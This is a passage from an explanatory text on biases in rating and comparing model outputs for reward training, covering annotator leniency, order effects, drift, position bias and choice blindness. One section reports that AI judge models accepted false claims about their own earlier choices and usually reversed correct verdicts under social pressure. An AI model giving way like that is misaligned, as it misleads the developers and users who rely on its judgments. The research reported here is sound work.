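log(P(higher score) / P(lower score)) = quality − rater severity − dimension severity − threshold

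If one rater is 1 unit more severe (less lenient) than another, the more severe rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighboring scores are lower by a factor of 2.72. Each step on the scale has its own threshold, so moving from 4 to 5 can be harder than moving from 1 to 2. Plain averaging ignores this difference.

Even with these adjustments, the model's predictions of the human scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.89 points on a five-point scale. That error includes ordinary noise and anything the formula leaves out. Cong and colleagues' version gives all raters the same thresholds, so it can't represent one person using a wider range of scores than another. It also doesn't account for carry-over from the previous item.

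### Why an isolated rating still has a context

Annotators who see one output at a time still remember the earlier ones. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that annotators' judgments of hate speech and offensive language in tweets changed with the order of the tweets.

Psychologists use several overlapping terms for such effects. Assimilation is a shift in a score toward the items just seen, and contrast is a shift away from them. Anchoring, which usually produces assimilation, occurs when the annotator starts from an earlier value, such as the first score they gave that day, and adjusts it too little. Drift is a gradual change in the annotator's standard over a session. In the formula above, assimilation makes c positive, contrast makes it negative, and drift changes b over time.

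Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carry-over between ratings in existing datasets. They predicted each score from the item's quality and the score the same worker gave the previous item. If workers judged each item independently, the previous score would not improve the prediction.

In their largest dataset, workers used a 100-point slider to score translations from Spanish into English, a format that translation researchers call direct assessment. At least 15 workers scored each of the 12 sets of 100 translations. Each extra point that reliable workers gave one translation added about 0.03 points to their score for the next, compared with 0.19 for workers whose scores had failed quality checks. The effect on reliable workers faded with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last.

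The difference between extremes was larger than the effect of 0.03. Translations that followed a low-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a high-scoring one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order and so tended to make the same error. There were only 12 orders, so part of this gap could be due to chance, if good translations happened to follow good ones. The estimate of 0.03 may be too low, because Mathur and colleagues measured quality by averaging the workers' own scores, which already contained some of the shared bias.

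Carry-over hardly affects a comparison of whole translation systems if the order is random, because each system's outputs follow good and bad items about as often as any other system's do. It matters more for a reward model, which trains on the scores of individual outputs.

The effect went the other way on two tasks with two possible labels. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events had happened first. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, giving one label lowered the odds of giving it again on the next item by about 16% on the first task and 43% on the second. The data fit either contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical answers is due to end.

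### The last item and the ones before it

Studies of search results also disagree about the direction. In 2013, Falk Scholer and colleagues asked 82 people to rate documents' relevance to a search topic on a four-point scale. The first 20 documents were of high, medium or low quality, depending on the group. People who started with low-quality documents rated the next 28 about 0.3 points higher than people who started with high-quality ones. Researchers call this threshold priming because the early documents set the threshold for the later ones.

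Shokouhi and colleagues found mostly the opposite in 2015, when raters judged two documents in a row. After a "perfect" document, raters were substantially more likely to call the second one perfect too.

Thomas and colleagues observed the same attraction at Bing, in more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges. When the first label in a session was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". Leniency alone could explain that figure, since a lenient judge tends to give high labels throughout a session. Leniency does not as easily explain why, from the second label onward, each label was less likely than the one before it to match the first, until the first label's influence disappeared some time after the tenth. A judge's fixed leniency would have raised the chance of a match equally throughout the session.

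Experiments with simple sounds suggest how scores could shift toward recent items and away from earlier ones. In an absolute identification task, a person hears tones that differ only in loudness and gives each one its number in the series. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviewed decades of these experiments, in which people's answers are biased toward the previous tone and, more weakly, away from the tones before it.

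Stewart and colleagues explain this with a model in which people keep no long-term memory of how loud each numbered tone is. They judge the difference between the current tone and the last one, then combine it with the last tone's correct number, which the experimenter has just told them. In one experiment that fits this account, people confused neighboring tones less when each tone was at most one step from the last than when the order was random.

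Shokouhi's group measured the influence of the previous item, and Scholer's mostly measured the influence of items further back, so their opposite results are roughly what we would expect from the tone experiments. The match is loose because the contrast between tones fades as more tones intervene, while the groups Scholer's team compared differed over 28 documents. Annotators also rarely learn the correct score of the item they have just rated.

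Psychologists still dispute whether people judge stimuli only by the differences between them, as Stewart's model assumes. In *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), Brown, Marley and Lacouture argued that the model had trouble predicting an increase in accuracy they had found after large jumps between stimuli. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model predicts the increase but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* later reported two experiments that also provided evidence against the relative account. If people do store a standard, training annotators to remember what a 5 looks like is more promising than it would be under Stewart's model. But the sequence effects themselves are well established. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater also found strong ones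 when people assigned stimuli to categories, a task that resembles deciding whether an answer is acceptable.

### Drift and the surrounding pool

Annotators' standards also change from hour to hour. At Bing, scores rose by about 1.1 points out of 100 per hour of a session. The differences between consecutive scores shrank, and judges spent less time on each label, which Thomas and colleagues attribute to fatigue more than to growing skill. Time of day had a larger effect, with scores 3.8 points below average late at night and 2.7 points above it in the early afternoon. If judges rated an old search engine's results at 4 a.m. and a new one's at 2 p.m., the new one could score several points higher because of the schedule alone.

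Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010), in *Relatively Relevant*, found evidence of drift in test collections from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running evaluation of search systems. They examined pairs of nearly identical documents judged by the same assessor for the same topic. In one collection, pairs given the same judgment were an average of 165 places apart in the assessor's list, while those given different judgments were 248 places apart. The distances were 207 and 455 in a second collection, and 63 and 89 in a third. Careless slips should have produced about equal distances. The shift was also greater between "partially relevant" and "highly relevant" than between "not relevant" and "highly relevant", so judgments of middling documents were the least stable.

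An annotator's standard also depends on the whole pool of items, much as the range of a visible batch affects how people use a scale. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, had people judge the same documents mixed in with different sets of other documents. People called the test documents relevant 54% of the time when the other documents were a random or borderline selection, but only 42% of the time when the others had been selected as likely to be relevant.

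If annotators of model outputs behave the same way, their standards will rise as models improve. An answer that received a 6 among last year's outputs might receive a 5 among this year's, and average ratings could stay flat while the outputs got better.

A developer can prevent these sequence effects in an AI judge by sending it each output in a separate request, but the judge may show them when it scores a list. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, four passages that were either irrelevant or highly relevant, then the same four fairly relevant passages in both cases. On most topics, all the models scored the later passages lower when the first four were highly relevant, as people had done in Scholer's experiment. With longer lists, the largest Llama model no longer showed the effect, or showed the reverse.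 In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), Chen, Fang and colleagues proposed assigning the model a personality profile to reduce the effect.

But separate requests don't remove leniency. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine language models with human raters of hate speech and found systematic differences in severity and use of the rating scale.

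### Ties at the top of the scale

When most outputs are good, many of them get the same high score. Suppose an annotator's impressions of a model's outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the annotator rounds each impression to the nearest whole number but can't go above 7. If the average impression is 8, most outputs get a 7, even though the typical impression is a full point higher.

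| Average impression | Average recorded score | Outputs scored 7 | Chance that two outputs tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 7% | 27% |
| 6 | 5.9 | 31% | 30% |
| 7 | 6.6 | 69% | 54% |
| 8 | 6.9 | 93% | 87% |

An improvement from 5 to 6 raises the recorded average by 0.9 points, but an improvement from 7 to 8 raises it by only 0.3. A reward model trained on these scores learns to treat tied outputs as equally good, even when the annotator could easily have picked the better one.

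Adding points to a rating scale has limited benefit. In the experiments that Stewart and colleagues reviewed, people's answers carried at most about 2.3 bits of information about the pitch or loudness of a tone, equivalent to identifying five tones perfectly. Adding more tones to the set didn't raise the limit. Annotators may be able to distinguish more than five levels of quality, because texts differ in many ways at once, but probably not all 100 levels on a 100-point scale.

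*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which people scored the same model responses from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. Their scores agreed most closely with AI judges' scores on the 0 to 5 scale. This doesn't prove that the 0 to 5 scale is the most valid, because people and AI judges could share the same mistakes.

Developers can also make room at the top of the scale by using harder prompts or by raising the requirements for a score of 7. Either change makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

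### Corrections and when they fail

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each annotator the items in a different random order. The same translation then follows a bad one for some annotators and a good one for others, so the errors tend to cancel when the scores are averaged. This doesn't help when only one annotator scores each output, because the previous item's effect stays in that score. Random ordering also can't correct for the effect of the pool's overall quality, which is the same in any order.

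Mixing prompts within a session may also help. Thomas and colleagues suggest this because clearly different items encourage people to judge each one separately. Mathur and colleagues' data weakly support the idea. Their workers rated the emotions in news headlines, with six other ratings between two ratings of the same emotion. Good workers showed no significant carry-over, but the dataset was small.

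OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT scored all the outputs for one prompt in a row, so they didn't have to reread the prompt.

Calibration items are outputs that researchers include to set or check an annotator's standard. Scholer's group recommended showing assessors documents of several quality levels early on. Researchers can also mix the same items into every annotator's work and use the ratings to measure how lenient each person is. In the translation dataset, 30 of every 100 items served as checks: 10 deliberately damaged translations, 10 human translations and 10 repeats.

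A handful of shared items gives only a rough correction for annotator leniency. With a typical error of 0.89 points, as in Cong and colleagues' data, ten shared items give one annotator's leniency to within about 0.3 points and the difference between two annotators to within about 0.4. Calibration also fails when annotators recognize the shared items and take extra care with them, or when the items are all much worse than current models' outputs.

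Defining the scale points, for example "5 = correct, with minor omissions", may do little to bring annotators' standards closer together, because each annotator still has to decide which omissions are minor. In *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012), two assessors judged some legal documents from a general description of the topic and others from detailed guidelines. The guidelines did not significantly increase agreement. Two assessors are too few to settle the matter, but Bing's judges also disagreed widely after reading their long guidelines.

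Another common correction, per-annotator standardization, needs no extra items. Researchers subtract each annotator's average from that annotator's scores and divide by the standard deviation, which removes differences in leniency and spread. In the earlier example, P averaged 4.4 and Q averaged 4.6. After standardizing, P averages 0.8 and Q averages −0.8, which restores the correct order.

Standardization works there because both annotators scored some answers from each model. If the strict annotator had scored only P's answers and the lenient one only Q's, subtracting each annotator's average would have given both models an average score of exactly 0. The method assumes that every annotator saw outputs of about the same average quality and variety. Random assignment makes this roughly true for annotators who score hundreds of outputs, but not for someone who scores six.

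The Rasch model avoids this assumption by using outputs that several annotators have scored. If two people rated the same outputs and one consistently gave lower scores, the model attributes the difference to severity. It requires shared outputs that link all the annotators, directly or through other annotators. It also assumes that each person's severity stays constant, so its estimates can be wrong if severity drifts.

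Researchers can also have the same annotators score every system, in equal proportions. Each person's fixed leniency then raises or lowers all the systems' scores equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Drift still does if the annotators score one system's outputs before the other's, so Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing the work for all systems at the same time. That isn't possible for a model built later, and by then the original annotators may have left or changed their standards. Researchers can estimate how much the scoring has changed by having the current annotators rescore some of the old outputs.

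### What isolated ratings do well

If leniency and drift are under control, researchers can compare isolated ratings across prompts. Suppose a model's answers average 6.1 on cooking questions and 3.4 on tax questions, with annotators assigned at random to both. The developer learns that the model is weaker on tax questions, which choices between pairs of tax answers would not have shown. This depends on annotators holding both subjects to the same standard. If they make allowances for hard questions, the scores understate the problem with the tax answers.

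An isolated rating also resembles ordinary chatbot use, in which most people ask a question and see one answer. If the answer leaves out something useful, an annotator with nothing to compare it with may not notice, and the user may not either. Isolated ratings are therefore a reasonable way to predict whether users will be satisfied. The resemblance is less helpful for judging accuracy, because an invented fact can harm a user who never notices it. Annotators who rate accuracy need the time and sources to check the answer, even though many users won't check it.

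## Comparing two outputs side by side

An annotator who compares two answers only has to decide which is better, without working out what a 5 means or remembering the standard they used yesterday. The usual argument for comparison is that people make this decision more reliably than they rate a single item on a scale. The idea goes back to Louis Thurstone, who intended his 1927 model of comparison to apply to qualities such as the excellence of handwriting as well as to weights and sounds.

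Part of the advantage is arithmetic. A lenient annotator thinks better of both outputs, so the leniency drops out of the difference between them. Thurstone's formula covers this and any other error that the two impressions share:

variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here σ_A and σ_B are the typical errors in the annotator's impressions of the two outputs, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. Suppose output A is 1 point better than output B, and each impression is typically off by 1 point. If the errors are uncorrelated, the annotator picks A 76% of the time. This rises to 84% if the correlation is 0.5, and to 94% if it is 0.8.

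But shared errors also cancel when one annotator scores both outputs separately and a researcher subtracts one score from the other. Direct comparison does better only if it also reduces the noise, perhaps because the annotator reads both outputs with the same questions in mind. Whether it does depends on the task. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, direct comparison helped with circles and piano notes but not with advertising taglines, which are probably more like chatbot answers.

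### Evidence from marking students' work

Exam boards usually have teachers score essays against a marking scheme, and the teachers often disagree. In comparative judgment, a teacher sees two students' work and picks the better piece. Software then fits a model such as Bradley–Terry to many teachers' choices to place each piece on a scale. Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, argued in 2012 that this method could replace detailed marking schemes for writing, art and portfolios. In his trials, it was often considerably more reliable than ordinary marking.

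Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, estimates how much of the variation in the final scale comes from consistent differences between the pieces rather than chance. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 such assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two pieces, so 100 essays would need 500 to 700 judgments to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90.

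Comparisons can produce a reliable order, but this doesn't show that one comparison is more reliable than one score, because averaging many scores also raises reliability. At the speeds of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, making enough comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70 would take about 10 to 13 minutes per piece, long enough to score each piece at least twice against a rubric. In preference datasets, annotators typically judge each pair only one to five times and compare most outputs with only a few others, so the high reliabilities from educational assessments don't carry over to a single preference label.

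Some of the high figures were also inflated. Pollitt's version is adaptive, meaning that the software pairs pieces that seem close in quality, because those comparisons are the most informative. In 2015 Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a high reliability statistic even when the judges choose at random. The statistic is

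reliability = (variance of the estimated qualities − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated qualities

If the estimates have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.4, the reliability is (4 − 0.4)/4 = 0.9. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. One essay wins its first three comparisons by luck, so the software rates it highly. With random pairing, it is then compared with average essays, wins about half the time, and falls back toward the middle. With adaptive pairing, it is compared with other lucky essays. It still wins about half the time, but its rating stays high because its opponents are also rated highly. More comparisons shrink the calculated standard errors without removing this false spread in the ratings, which is counted in the formula as real differences in quality.

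Pollitt replied that the inflation would be much smaller in a realistic assessment, where the essays differ and the judges can see it. Other researchers have proposed pairing rules that limit the problem, for example by using more random pairs before choosing pairs adaptively. A more direct check is to split the judges into two groups, run the whole procedure separately for each, and see whether the two scales agree, since chance results in one group are unlikely to recur in the other. Developers who use early preference results to choose which outputs to compare next could run the same check.

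### How comparison changes what people value

Comparisons and scores might measure different things even if both were perfectly reliable. Most outputs have strengths and weaknesses, and how much weight an annotator gives each quality can depend on whether they see another output beside it.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors shopping for a secondhand music dictionary, with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and named a price for each, while others saw only one. Psychologists call the first arrangement joint evaluation and the second separate evaluation. The average prices were:

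| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation | $19 | $27 |
| Separate evaluation | $24 | $20 |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the bigger one, while those who saw only one offered more if it was the undamaged dictionary. The difference in offers among students who saw only one was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), but the change between the two arrangements was very unlikely to be due to chance.

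Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, has four steps:

1. Some qualities are easy to judge alone and others are hard. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.
2. In separate evaluation, people can't tell whether a value on the hard quality is good or bad, so it barely affects their judgment. The easy quality mostly decides the price.
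3. In joint evaluation, people can see which option is ahead on each quality. The hard quality gains weight, while the easy one gains less because people could already judge it.
4. If the options pull in opposite directions, and the difference on the hard quality is large or important enough, the preference reverses.

How hard a quality is to judge depends on what the judge knows. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, tested this by asking 294 students to rate an invented university applicant from 0 to 10. Each student saw one of four possible scores for the applicant on an unfamiliar exam. With no other information, students rated an applicant with 1,100 points 5.1 on average and one with 1,400 points 5.8, a difference that could be due to chance. When students learned that the worst possible score was 1,100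 and the best was 1,400, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3.

The same kind of information can remove a preference reversal. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced two CD players. One held 20 discs, and the other held 5 but had less distortion. The distortion was given as a percentage that few people could interpret. Students valued the 20-disc player at $256 and the clearer one at $212 in separate evaluation, but at $204 and $228 in joint evaluation. Other students first learned the usual range of distortion for CD players. They valued the clearer player more in both arrangements: $222 versus $177 in separate evaluation, and $222 versus $186 in joint evaluation.

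If the hypothesis holds for model outputs, isolated ratings and comparisons should differ most when annotators know little about the range of possible answers. Besides aligning annotators' standards, calibration examples would then make qualities such as completeness easier to judge without a second answer.

### A weaker effect in a larger replication

Hsee also asked students to set salaries for two computer programmers. One had written 70 programs in an invented language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. The students knew what the grades meant, but had little idea how many KY programs were a lot. In separate evaluation, they offered the programmer with better grades $32,700 and the more experienced one $26,800. In joint evaluation, they offered the more experienced programmer slightly more, $33,200 compared with $31,200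 for the one with better grades.

Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated this experiment with 896 Americans in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed and accepted the methods before data collection. In separate evaluation, the programmer with better grades again received higher offers on average, by nearly half a standard deviation (g = 0.47). In joint evaluation, the two programmers received almost identical offers (g = 0.05), so comparison removed the preference for better grades but didn't reverse it.

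The original experiment had not firmly established a full reversal, so the lack of one in the replication is less damaging. The original $2,000 lead in joint evaluation could have been due to chance (p = 0.1). Wong and Feldman also kept the five-point grade scale, which is unfamiliar to many Americans, and suggest that attitudes toward grades and experience may have changed since the 1990s.

Almost all of the change came from the offer to the more experienced programmer. On a scale of $10,000 steps, that offer rose from an average of 3.89 in separate evaluation to 4.80 in joint evaluation, while the average offer to the programmer with better grades barely moved, from 4.94 to 4.90. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, because experience was the strength that was hard to judge alone.

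In all of these experiments, people gave the same kind of answer, a price, a salary or a rating, whether they saw one option or two. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, point out that studies comparing choices with ratings typically show the options together for choices and one at a time for ratings, so a difference could come from the kind of answer or from how the options were shown. The kind of answer can matter by itself. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which everyone saw several products together. People who had to choose one favored cheaper, lower-quality products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each one favored products like a $179 Panasonic. An annotator who scores both outputs in a pair might therefore prefer a different output from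 one who sees the same pair and picks a winner.

Lemli and Landy also compared joint evaluation with judging options one after another. Their participants judged the ethics of funding cancer treatments, some of which saved more patients while others caused less suffering. People gave survival more weight when they saw two treatments together. Judging options one after another is closer to ordinary annotation than Hsee's separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one option, because annotators who score several answers in a row remember the earlier ones.

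### A fluent answer and a more complete one

Suppose a user asks what to check before buying a used car from a private seller. Answer A lists six checks in clear, friendly prose. Answer B is stiff and repetitive but lists nine checks, including whether the seller still owes money on the car.

An annotator who sees only A can easily tell that it reads well, and has no reason to think its six checks leave anything out. An annotator who sees only B notices the clumsy writing but may not realize that nine checks is unusually thorough. Rated separately, A might therefore get a 6 and B a 5. An annotator who sees both can notice that A lacks the loan check in B, and choose B.

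This prediction is inferred from experiments on dictionaries, CD players and job candidates, in which people saw two or three labeled facts about each option. An annotator, by contrast, has to find the differences between two answers by reading them. The closest parallel in Hsee and colleagues' review is a series of experiments in which students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who covered little material than to duller ones who covered more. The psychologist Herbert Marsh suggested in 1984 that students can judge a lecturer's expressiveness in isolation but have no clear standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that students who compared lectures would give more weight to the content. The lecture experiments had not tested this explanation.

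The prediction may not hold for every annotator. A mechanic already knows what a complete answer should include and would probably mark A down without seeing B. A hurried annotator might overlook the missing check even when comparing the two answers, and favor the longer one. Comparison also makes differences in style easier to see, and style can sway AI judges when they compare pairs.

Side-by-side comparison may help annotators catch factual errors. If one answer gives 2019 as the year a law took effect and the other gives 2021, at least one is wrong, and the annotator knows to look up the date. Either date might seem fine on its own. But if both answers contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, and their agreement can make the mistake look correct. Some machine translation evaluations use the differences between outputs by having people mark errors in two translations side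 by side.

### Which judgment should count?

Some of Hsee's other experiments make a strong case for joint evaluation. In one, people priced dinnerware sets from a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers, nine of which were broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. People who saw both sets offered more for the larger one, but people who saw only one set offered more if it was the smaller one. Separate evaluation therefore favored the set that was worse by any practical standard. Wong and Feldman note that a preregistered replication of the paper containing this experiment was mostly successful.

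An answer with many correct facts and a few false ones resembles the larger set, except that a buyer can throw away the broken saucers, while a reader doesn't know which facts are false. Because visible flaws weigh heavily in separate judgment, it could be the better way to rate a long answer with errors.

Hsee and colleagues do not recommend joint evaluation for every purpose. They describe a shopper choosing between two loudspeakers, an attractive one and an ugly one that sounds slightly better. In the store, the shopper hears the difference and buys the ugly one. At home, with nothing to compare it with, they can't tell that it sounds better, but they see every day that it is ugly. If the goal is to enjoy the speaker, the comparison led them to the worse choice.

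Hsee and Zhang developed this objection in *Distinction Bias* (2004). They argue that people who compare options overestimate how much a difference in degree will matter to somebody who experiences only one. Differences in kind, such as winning or losing money, still matter to a person who sees one option, so comparison shouldn't exaggerate them. A difference in amount can also become a difference in kind if a well-known reference point lies between the two amounts.

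In the first experiment, 249 students imagined they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some predicted their happiness on a nine-point scale for each of four possible sales figures, while others did so for only one.

| Copies sold | Four figures in view | One figure in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Students who saw all the figures expected to be 5.2 points happier with 240 sales than with 80. For students who saw one figure, the difference was 0.7 points. But students who saw one figure were much happier with 80 sales than with none, and those who saw all the figures underestimated that difference. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grades, which students can judge without a comparison, the two groups gave almost the same answers.

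These students only imagined being happy, but another experiment involved real experiences. Students in China wrote either about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Other students chose between these options for the writers and were told to pick whichever would make them happiest. Of these choosers, 65% picked the failure and the bigger chocolate. On a scale from −4 to +4, writers given that option rated their experience −0.7 on average, while those who wrote about a success rated it 2.4. The choosers expected the larger chocolate to matter a good deal, but it made no detectable difference to people who had seen only one size.

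In 2021, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and found the same pattern for book sales. But FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an open-science group's catalog of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed. The bias is therefore better established for imagined outcomes than for what people actually experience, which is the more relevant case.

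Annotators who compare model outputs side by side may reward differences no user would notice. Suppose two answers explain a tax rule correctly, one with three examples and the other with five. Most annotators comparing them might pick the answer with five. A user who saw only the answer with three might have been just as satisfied, and might even have preferred the shorter text.

Reward models can magnify the problem. A Bradley–Terry model uses agreement among annotators to estimate how much better one output is than another, but annotators can easily agree on a trivial difference once they see it, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice. The language model may then learn to add more examples to every answer.

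But users' satisfaction isn't always the right test. The user in the used-car example would never notice the missing loan check but could lose the car. Comparison deserves more trust when a difference has consequences outside the conversation, as this one does, than when it only makes an answer more pleasant to read. To judge friendliness or the number of examples, a developer could reasonably ask people who see only one answer.

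### The effect of position

An answer's position on the screen may also affect which one the annotator prefers. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Because the experiment used four items, it doesn't predict which of two answers an annotator would favor, but it does show that asking people about their reasons won't reveal a position effect.

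Adding one term to the Bradley–Terry formula describes a preference for the left side:

P(left output wins) = sigmoid(r_left − r_right + β)

If β is 0.4, the left output wins 60% of the time when the two are equally good. A developer who always put the new model's output on the left would see it beat an equally good old model 60% to 40%, and collecting more judgments would make this false result look more certain.

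The standard control is to randomize which output appears on each side. In the same example, each model then wins half the time. If one output is better by a reward gap of 1, annotators pick it about 80% of the time on the left and 65% on the right. The average is 72%, close to the 73% expected without a position effect. Randomization does not correct individual judgments, though, so if only one annotator judges each pair, the position effect stays in the data as extra noise. An annotator who always clicks the left side produces labels no better than coin flips, even though the dataset looks balanced.

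Random placement also makes such annotators easier to find. A person who judges 50 randomly arranged pairs should choose the left side about 25 times, usually within 3 or 4, so choosing it 40 times would be strong evidence of a problem. Researchers can also estimate β from the data and account for it when they fit the rewards.

A more expensive control is to show every pair in both orders, preferably to different people, because one person might remember their first choice. With an AI judge, a developer can submit both orders as separate requests and treat the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. This removes a consistent preference for one side, but not biases toward features of the output, such as a preference for longer text.

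### Do annotators have a settled preference?

Arguments about which format is more accurate usually assume that an annotator already prefers one output, and that the format reveals this preference more or less clearly. Some psychologists think people often construct a preference while answering. Hsee's reversals fit that view, since people favored one dictionary when the two were judged separately and the other when they were judged side by side. Research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice when somebody has switched their choice, challenges the assumption more directly. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then received the other photograph. They noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and often explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

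In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to preference data. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of short chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset, with left and right placement randomized. Half of the choices were followed by a page that showed one response, under a heading that said the participant had selected it as the better one, and asked for a written reason. Four of these pages showed the response the participant had rejected. The pages had no A or B labels and didn't show the other response.

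Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants caught none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the switch, they praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The 91% of switches that went unreported doesn't measure how often preference labels are wrong, because Wu made the switches after participants had chosen, when an ordinary annotation platform would already have recorded the correct click. Many participants may have preferred one response and then forgotten which, since both texts were unfamiliar and only one remained on the screen. Others may have noticed and said nothing. Besides the 11 people who caught at least one switch, nine caught none but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Some participants who didn't report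 a switch still gave reasons that matched their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something of their first preference.

The study provides stronger evidence about written reasons. An annotator can write a plausible justification for a choice they never made, and in Wu's data these justifications did not differ from genuine ones in length or timing. Researchers who collect reasons should therefore keep both outputs and the recorded choice on the screen while the annotator writes, though the reasons may still not be the ones that led to the choice.

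To test what would happen if many labels really were wrong, Wu also trained reward models on the Anthropic data with some labels reversed. With a small model, reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy on new pairs by 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem. The average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses fell faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed. With a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

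When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the reward signal was nearly eliminated, while reversing the clearest 30% left most of it intact. Annotators are most likely to lack a settled preference on close pairs, but the test exaggerates the harm from their indecision. An annotator who can't decide would pick the wrong output about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every close pair and so consistently taught the reward model the opposite preference.

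AI judges can also lack settled preferences. Wu told 15 models from 2024 and 2025 that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only the letter of the chosen response, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 52% of the time, up from 1.5% when its reasoning was included. Nearly all the models were susceptible to social pressure. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time. These models are no longer the strongest available, but the same tests would work on newer judges.

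None of this favors isolated ratings over comparisons, because Wu didn't test whether people would defend a score they had never given. Such a test could, for example, show someone who rated an answer 3 a record that they had rated it 5. People may be just as willing to explain the wrong score.

Asking the same annotator to judge the same pair again is a better test of whether a preference is settled, since it measures the judgment itself instead of the annotator's memory of it. Repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched the first ones 68% of the time. If each judgment were a choice between two responses, annotators could have reached that figure by having a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and guessing on the rest, or by having a weak preference on every pair and picking their favorite about 80% of the time. Two judgments per pair can't separate these explanations, but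 several could, because under the first explanation annotators would give the same answer every time on some pairs and split about evenly on the others.

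## Judging three or more outputs together

A third output gives an annotator more to read and can change their opinion of the first two. Annotators who score the whole batch judge each output partly against the others. If they instead pick a favorite, an output that nobody wants can still change which of the other two they choose.

### How the batch sets the scale

In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range–frequency theory to describe how people rate an item they see among others. According to the theory, they combine the item's position between the lowest and highest items with the number of items it beats. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write it as a weighted average:

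judgment = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R = (quality − lowest quality) / (highest quality − lowest quality)

F = number of worse items / (number of items − 1)

R is the range value and F is the rank value. Both run from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best, and w is the weight a person gives to range.

Suppose output X has a quality of 60 on a hidden 100-point scale, and an annotator scores it from 1 to 7 in a batch of five. If w is 0.5 and the annotator spreads their judgments over the whole 1-to-7 scale, the score is 1 + 6 × judgment.

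| Qualities in the batch | R for X | F for X | Score for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, **60**, 70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5.65 |
| 50, **60**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.35 |
| 20, 30, 40, **60**, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| 20, **60**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.25 |

Output X scores nearly 6 among weak outputs and just over 2 among strong ones. The last two batches have the same highest and lowest quality, so X's range value is the same in both. Its score still differs by 1.5 points because it beats three outputs in one batch and only one in the other.

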